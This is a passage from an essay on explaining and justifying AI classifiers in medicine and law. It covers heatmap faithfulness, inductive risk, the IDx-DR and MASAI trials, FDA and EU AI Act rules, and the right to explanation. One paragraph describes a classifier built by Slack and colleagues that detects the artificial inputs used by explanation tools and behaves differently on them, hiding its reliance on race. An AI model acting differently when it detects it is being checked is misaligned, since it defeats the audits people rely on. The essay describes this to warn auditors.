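The difference may lie in what people could do with the heatmap. If it highlights a supposed scratch or lesion, they can look there and decide for themselves whether anything is wrong. But if a model has classified a patient as ill because she is old, there may be nothing to find in the highlighted area, and a doctor has to infer from this that the model is unreliable. A heatmap can therefore help people without being faithful, since one that highlighted the defect would be useful even if the network had responded to something else.

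Explanations can affect users' confidence more than their accuracy. In a 2024 study of 116 dermatologists, Tirtha Chanda and colleagues found that explanations for an AI system's melanoma diagnoses made the doctors more confident and more trusting, but no more accurate than when they used the same system without explanations. Greater confidence is good only if it is limited to the cases the system gets right.

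### False confidence

Researchers can become overconfident for the same reason. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of using mechanistic methods for safety. The other risks they list are methods that fail in deployment, malicious uses, and neglect of other work. They treat mechanistic interpretability as one method among many, and say it is unclear whether its current tools are suited to the failures that behavioural tests miss.

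An engineer might find the units that respond to haze, switch them off, and see the classifier's answers change as she expected. Her account of those units would be correct, but if the hospital's marker determines the label for one patient in twenty, she could easily overlook it. The hospital might then test the classifier less thoroughly because she had explained it. A wrong explanation would probably fail some test, but one that is right about most patients may pass them all.

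People can also produce misleading explanations on purpose. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a system that classified criminal defendants by race alone, yet LIME and SHAP often ranked an irrelevant feature as the most important. Both methods work by submitting altered records and observing how the output changes. The classifier checked for records that looked artificial and applied a rule that ignored race to those. The same trick could deceive an engineer who blacks out parts of an X-ray, so she should also test the classifier on unaltered X-rays of patients who differ in the feature she suspects.

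## What evidence a decision to deploy requires

A classifier may still make mistakes after passing every test its engineers can think of, so a hospital has to decide whether it is good enough to use. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s that evidence alone can't settle this kind of question, because the answer also depends on how bad a wrong decision would be.

### How much evidence is enough

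In 1953 Richard Rudner compared the claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Evidence can't make either claim certain, so people have to decide when it is strong enough, and they rightly demand much stronger evidence for the claim about the drug. Rudner concluded that scientists make a value judgement whenever they accept a hypothesis. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*.

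Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Classifiers seem to suit this arrangement, since the network outputs a probability *p* and the hospital chooses the threshold.

But Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that the consequences of error matter much earlier. In one of her examples, research on whether dioxin causes liver cancer in rats, pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides. Calling the doubtful slides cancerous raises the chance that a harmless chemical will be restricted, while calling them healthy raises the chance that people will stay exposed to a dangerous one. Radiologists face the same choice when they label a training image with a faint shadow, as do engineers when they decide how heavily to penalise missed cases. People have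 already made several such choices by the time the network outputs 0.3. A hospital can change the threshold much more easily than it can relabel the images.

### One classifier, two jobs

Consider again the classifier with 90% sensitivity and specificity, at the hospital where 5% of patients have pneumonia. After a holiday weekend, 1,000 X-rays are waiting, and the radiologists can read 20 an hour. If they read them in random order, the 50 patients with pneumonia will wait 25 hours on average.

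Suppose the radiologists start with the 140 X-rays that the classifier labels "pneumonia", which takes them 7 hours. The 45 pneumonia patients in this group wait 3.5 hours on average, and the 5 whom the classifier missed wait 28.5 hours. The average wait for all 50 falls to 6 hours. The missed patients wait only slightly longer than they would have without the classifier.

Now suppose the hospital acts on the labels without a radiologist reading the X-rays. Five patients with pneumonia go home untreated, and 95 people without it get antibiotics they don't need. If radiologists would have missed only two cases and raised 30 false alarms, relying on the classifier is worse for patients on both counts. The same 10% error rate is therefore acceptable in the first job but not in this one.

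The two jobs also call for different amounts of evidence. Suppose the hospital fears that sensitivity might really be as low as 60%.

| | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting the queue: average wait with pneumonia | 6 hours | 13 hours |
| Final verdict: pneumonia patients sent home untreated | 5 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

Sorting the queue cuts the average wait by nearly half even if the classifier flags only 60% of pneumonia cases, so the hospital needs only enough evidence to rule out a lower rate. By the same 95% standard as before, a test on six pneumonia patients could provide that evidence if the classifier flagged all six. To support a claim that the classifier misses fewer than 1% of cases, the hospital would need to test it on about 300 pneumonia patients with no misses.

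The classifier's mistakes do this little harm only while the radiologists read every X-ray in the queue with the same care. If they start skimming the X-rays at the bottom, or skip them on busy days, "no pneumonia" becomes a final diagnosis without anyone deciding that it should.

A final verdict from the classifier may also be acceptable where the alternative is worse, as in a clinic without a radiologist. Let *q* be the probability that a patient has pneumonia, and suppose that leaving pneumonia untreated is *k* times as bad as giving needless antibiotics. Treating the patient does less harm on average than not treating him if 1 − *q* < *kq*, or *q* > 1/(1 + *k*). This holds whether the evidence for *q* comes from counting cases or from studying the network. If *k* is 9, a doctor who can get no further evidence should treat anyone with more than a 10% chance of pneumonia. At 5% prevalence,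 a positive label raises the chance to 32%, so she should treat the patient even though he probably doesn't have pneumonia.

### The trial behind the first autonomous system

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to give a diagnostic result without a clinician also interpreting the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that led to this decision.

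The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices, none of whom had a diagnosis of retinopathy. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the AI system after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and three experienced readers graded these by majority vote without seeing the system's answers. Abràmoff had founded IDx, which makes the system and paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the results from IDx until the end.

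The researchers had usable results for 819 people. The system flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy, including all 16 with the most advanced form, and cleared 556 of the other 621. The researchers had recruited extra people with high blood sugar, and after statistical adjustment they put sensitivity at 87.2% and specificity at 90.7%.

Both figures were above the goals of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had discussed with the FDA. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%. The trial formally needed only to rule out a sensitivity below 75%, which it did comfortably. Another 40 people had no usable grading from the readers. If the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

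The system also gave no result for 33 people because their pictures weren't good enough, and 10 of them had more than mild retinopathy. An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues think the system did worse in the clinics partly because the readers had better pictures, showing more of the retina, than the system did.

A sensitivity of 87% would be alarming in some uses, but it is more acceptable here because a false alarm only leads to an appointment with an eye specialist, and the alternative was poor. Fewer than half of people with diabetes had the recommended eye examinations, and in three earlier studies ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* notes that systems like this select people for referral rather than give final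 diagnoses, and that the manufacturer accepts contractual liability, which is unusual. The worst outcome is probably a false "not detected" result that persuades somebody to skip her next examination. The trial didn't follow patients to see whether using the system saved anyone's sight.

### What the FDA wanted to know about its workings

IDx-DR is less opaque than CheXNet because its designers gave it separate detectors for signs that eye doctors already look for, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Most of the detectors are neural networks, and another algorithm combines their outputs. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that this design lowers the risk of racial bias because the signs are the same in all races. The trial found no significant effect of race on accuracy.

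Knowing what the detectors were for also helped the researchers interpret the finding that the system raised more false alarms in people under 65 than in older people. They suggest that it was mistaking a shiny layer in younger retinas for fatty deposits.

The FDA did ask about the design. In its summary of the decision, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, the agency notes that the company described its algorithms, and that the system can analyse the disease features that matter to a retina specialist. The decision also created a new category of device, and eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* contains the rules for it. Manufacturers must supply:

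- a full description of the software's technical parameters, including its algorithms
- clinical results under the expected conditions of use, with sensitivity, specificity and the share of positive and negative results that are right
- evidence of how much results vary with the user and the camera
- a training programme for users
- a plan for judging which later changes to the device could affect its safety or effectiveness.

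The rules require much more than a single accuracy figure, and several of the required entries resemble those in Ratti and Zuchowski's learning ensemble. But the rules don't clearly require a causally tested account of how the network classifies a photograph. A manufacturer could describe the network's layers, training data and threshold without knowing what any of its units had learned to detect.

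Makers of later systems have run similar trials. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of the AEYE-DS system, with more than 1,200 patients in total. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the system.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial was closer to a drug trial, because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI and followed them for two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) presents its final results.

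Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 Swedish women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual. In the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a screening that didn't detect them and the next scheduled one. They tend to be aggressive, and a good screening programme should result in few of them.

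| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI-supported screening. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show only that AI-supported screening was not much worse, which the researchers had defined in advance as ruling out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly met that standard.

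The choice of 20% is a judgement about inductive risk. Given the rate in the group without AI, a 20% increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. Whether tolerating that possibility is reasonable depends on what women and hospitals gain in return. With AI, according to Lund University, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and screening detected 29% more cancers.

The better sensitivity is encouraging, but the figure is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so it also rises if screening finds more cancers that would never have harmed anyone. Only a much longer trial could show whether fewer women die. MASAI tested software and radiologists working together, so it is not evidence that the software could replace the radiologists.

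None of these outcomes concerned how the software recognises cancer. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to use AI in screening, and the trial gives them better evidence than most hospitals have for their classifiers.

### Current guidance from the FDA

The FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 on how developers should document and maintain AI-enabled devices, but had not issued a final version by early October 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has made finalizing it a priority for the next twelve months. According to *AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FDA expects developers to describe a model's architecture, test it on representative populations, address bias and monitor performance after release. An architecture description covers how the network is built, which its designers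 know before training starts.

In August 2025, the FDA issued final guidance on planned changes to AI devices, according to the National Law Review. Developers can use it to set out changes in advance.

In August 2026 the FDA also published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, such as systems that answer questions in ordinary language. These devices accept too many kinds of input for anyone to test them all. The paper, as quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, suggests assessing their competence in a way inspired "by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed". Developers would first test a device's knowledge and behaviour outside the clinic, then confirm that it works in real or realistic clinical conditions.

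According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the discussion paper would grade risk along two axes: how much a device does by itself, from providing information to acting without supervision, and how serious the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong output. This is close to Rudner's argument. The discussion paper is not guidance and doesn't commit the FDA to anything.

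Medical examiners test whether students can recognise pneumonia without asking them to explain how their brains do it, so the comparison favours reliability evidence. But examiners can use a small sample of cases because they know roughly what else a student who passes can do. Models are less predictable. For example, they have answered questions about medical images even with the images removed, so their tests need to include checks that would be pointless for people.

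### What European law requires

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in many products that need outside approval under other safety laws, including many medical devices. Four of the Act's articles are relevant to whether anyone must understand how a classifier works.

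| Article | What it requires for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| 13, transparency | The system must be transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover its accuracy, its limitations and known risks. |
| 14, human oversight | The people overseeing it must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for over-reliance, and override or stop it. |
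| 15, accuracy | It must be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and perform consistently throughout its life. |
| 86, explanation | A person whom a decision seriously affects can ask the organisation that made it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. |

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the other three, but it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, so it probably won't have much effect before December 2027.

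Article 13 comes closest to requiring an understanding of the network, because "sufficiently transparent" could mean many things. But the article ties transparency to what users need to interpret the output, and it mentions information that helps explain an output only where applicable. A hospital could learn from the instructions that a classifier misses 10% of pneumonias and is unreliable on images from portable scanners, even if nobody knows what the classifier's units compute. The Act also requires technical documentation that covers the system's general logic, which developers can describe without analysing the trained network.

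Article 86 applies to the listed sensitive uses and not to medical devices as such, so a patient couldn't rely on it if an ordinary diagnostic classifier missed their pneumonia. The list does include systems for triage in emergency care. Patients might therefore have a right to an explanation when a classifier only sorts the emergency department's queue, but not when one makes the diagnosis.

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted a similar right in data protection law. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result, and that a complex mathematical formula wouldn't be enough. A complete list of a network's weights would also fail this test, because it wouldn't be intelligible to the customer.

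These laws therefore require organisations to inform the people who use a system and to explain certain decisions to the people affected. Neither duty requires them to understand the mechanism. An organisation could meet the first with good test results, but to meet the second it usually needs to know which facts about the person made the difference. Mechanistic understanding might help with either duty, especially if the organisation doubts its explanation method.

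### When the classifier judges people

A better accuracy figure wouldn't resolve the complaint of the customer who couldn't get a phone contract. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Andrew Smart and colleagues at Google develop this into a general objection. They accept that reliability can justify believing an opaque model's output, but deny that reliability alone can morally justify decisions with serious consequences for people.

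Smart and colleagues' main example is COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They argue that a decision to keep someone in prison is justified only if he can contest it and somebody can be held accountable for it. A prisoner can't contest a risk score or add circumstances that the model left out. The score also reflects how often people like him are rearrested, which doesn't establish why he in particular would be. This resembles the complaint in the Blue Bus case.

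Eric Loomis raised a related objection in Wisconsin after a judge considered his COMPAS score when sentencing him to prison. The company that made the program treated its method as a trade secret. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court allowed courts to use such scores, provided that judges received written warnings about their limitations and didn't let the score determine the sentence. A court could remove the secrecy by ordering disclosure, but a company can't disclose an understanding of its network that it doesn't have.

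Smart and colleagues don't ask for mechanistic understanding either. They think calls to open the black box are probably misplaced when the worry is whether to believe the output. For consequential decisions, they want a moral "wrapper" of human procedures around the model that lets people challenge its predictions and identify who is responsible. They go too far when they say that relying on a black box leaves no room for accountability, since they also hold that people remain responsible when models fail. A court can hold officials to account for using a score they had no good reason to trust.

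In "The Right to Explanation" (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people subject to powerful institutions need explanations because they have an interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent their own interests and values to those who make decisions about them. Before a decision, they need to know the rules so that they can plan. Afterwards, they need to know how the rules led to the result so that they can correct mistakes and object to unfair treatment.

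Suppose a lender's classifier is right about 95% of applicants, and it rejects a woman because a database wrongly attributes someone else's unpaid loan to her. The 95% figure doesn't help her contest the rejection. If the lender tells her that it rejected her because of an unpaid loan in 2023, she can prove that the loan wasn't hers. An account of which units in the network responded to the record wouldn't help her further.

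But her right depends on the explanation being faithful. If the lender's explanation method wrongly gives her income as the reason, she may spend months trying to earn more while the false record stays in place. Lenders could avoid this by using a readable model like Caruana's for such decisions, though it may be less accurate. They may also object that applicants who know the rules will game them, for instance by opening accounts they don't need. That is a reason to choose features that are hard to fake, but a weak reason not to tell an applicant what is in her own record.

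A reliabilist can accept nearly all of this and say that Smart and Vredenburgh are describing what institutions owe to people. That is a different question from whether the classifier's judgement is true or whether anyone is justified in believing it. If a program predicted reoffending perfectly, a defendant would still be entitled to hear the case against him and answer it. Likewise, a human judge who sent people to prison because they struck her as dangerous would be acting wrongly even if her hunches had an excellent record. Ximena can identify a quetzal by a hunch without wronging anybody, because she doesn't owe anyone her reasons.

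I think this reply is correct, and it explains why demands for explanation seem more urgent in courts and banks than in radiology. A patient and her doctor both want the diagnosis to be right, and a label of "pneumonia" isn't a judgement against her. The difference shrinks when a hospital uses a classifier to decide who gets the last intensive-care bed, because the patients' interests then conflict and those who don't get it can reasonably ask why.

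The explanations people are owed can also help correct wrong judgements. Suppose a lender rejects 1,000 people, 100 of them by mistake, and its explanations allow 60 of those 100 to prove the mistake. The number of wrong rejections falls to 40, although the classifier hasn't changed. The lender also learns of 60 mistakes it would otherwise have missed, because it doesn't find out whether people it rejected would have repaid.
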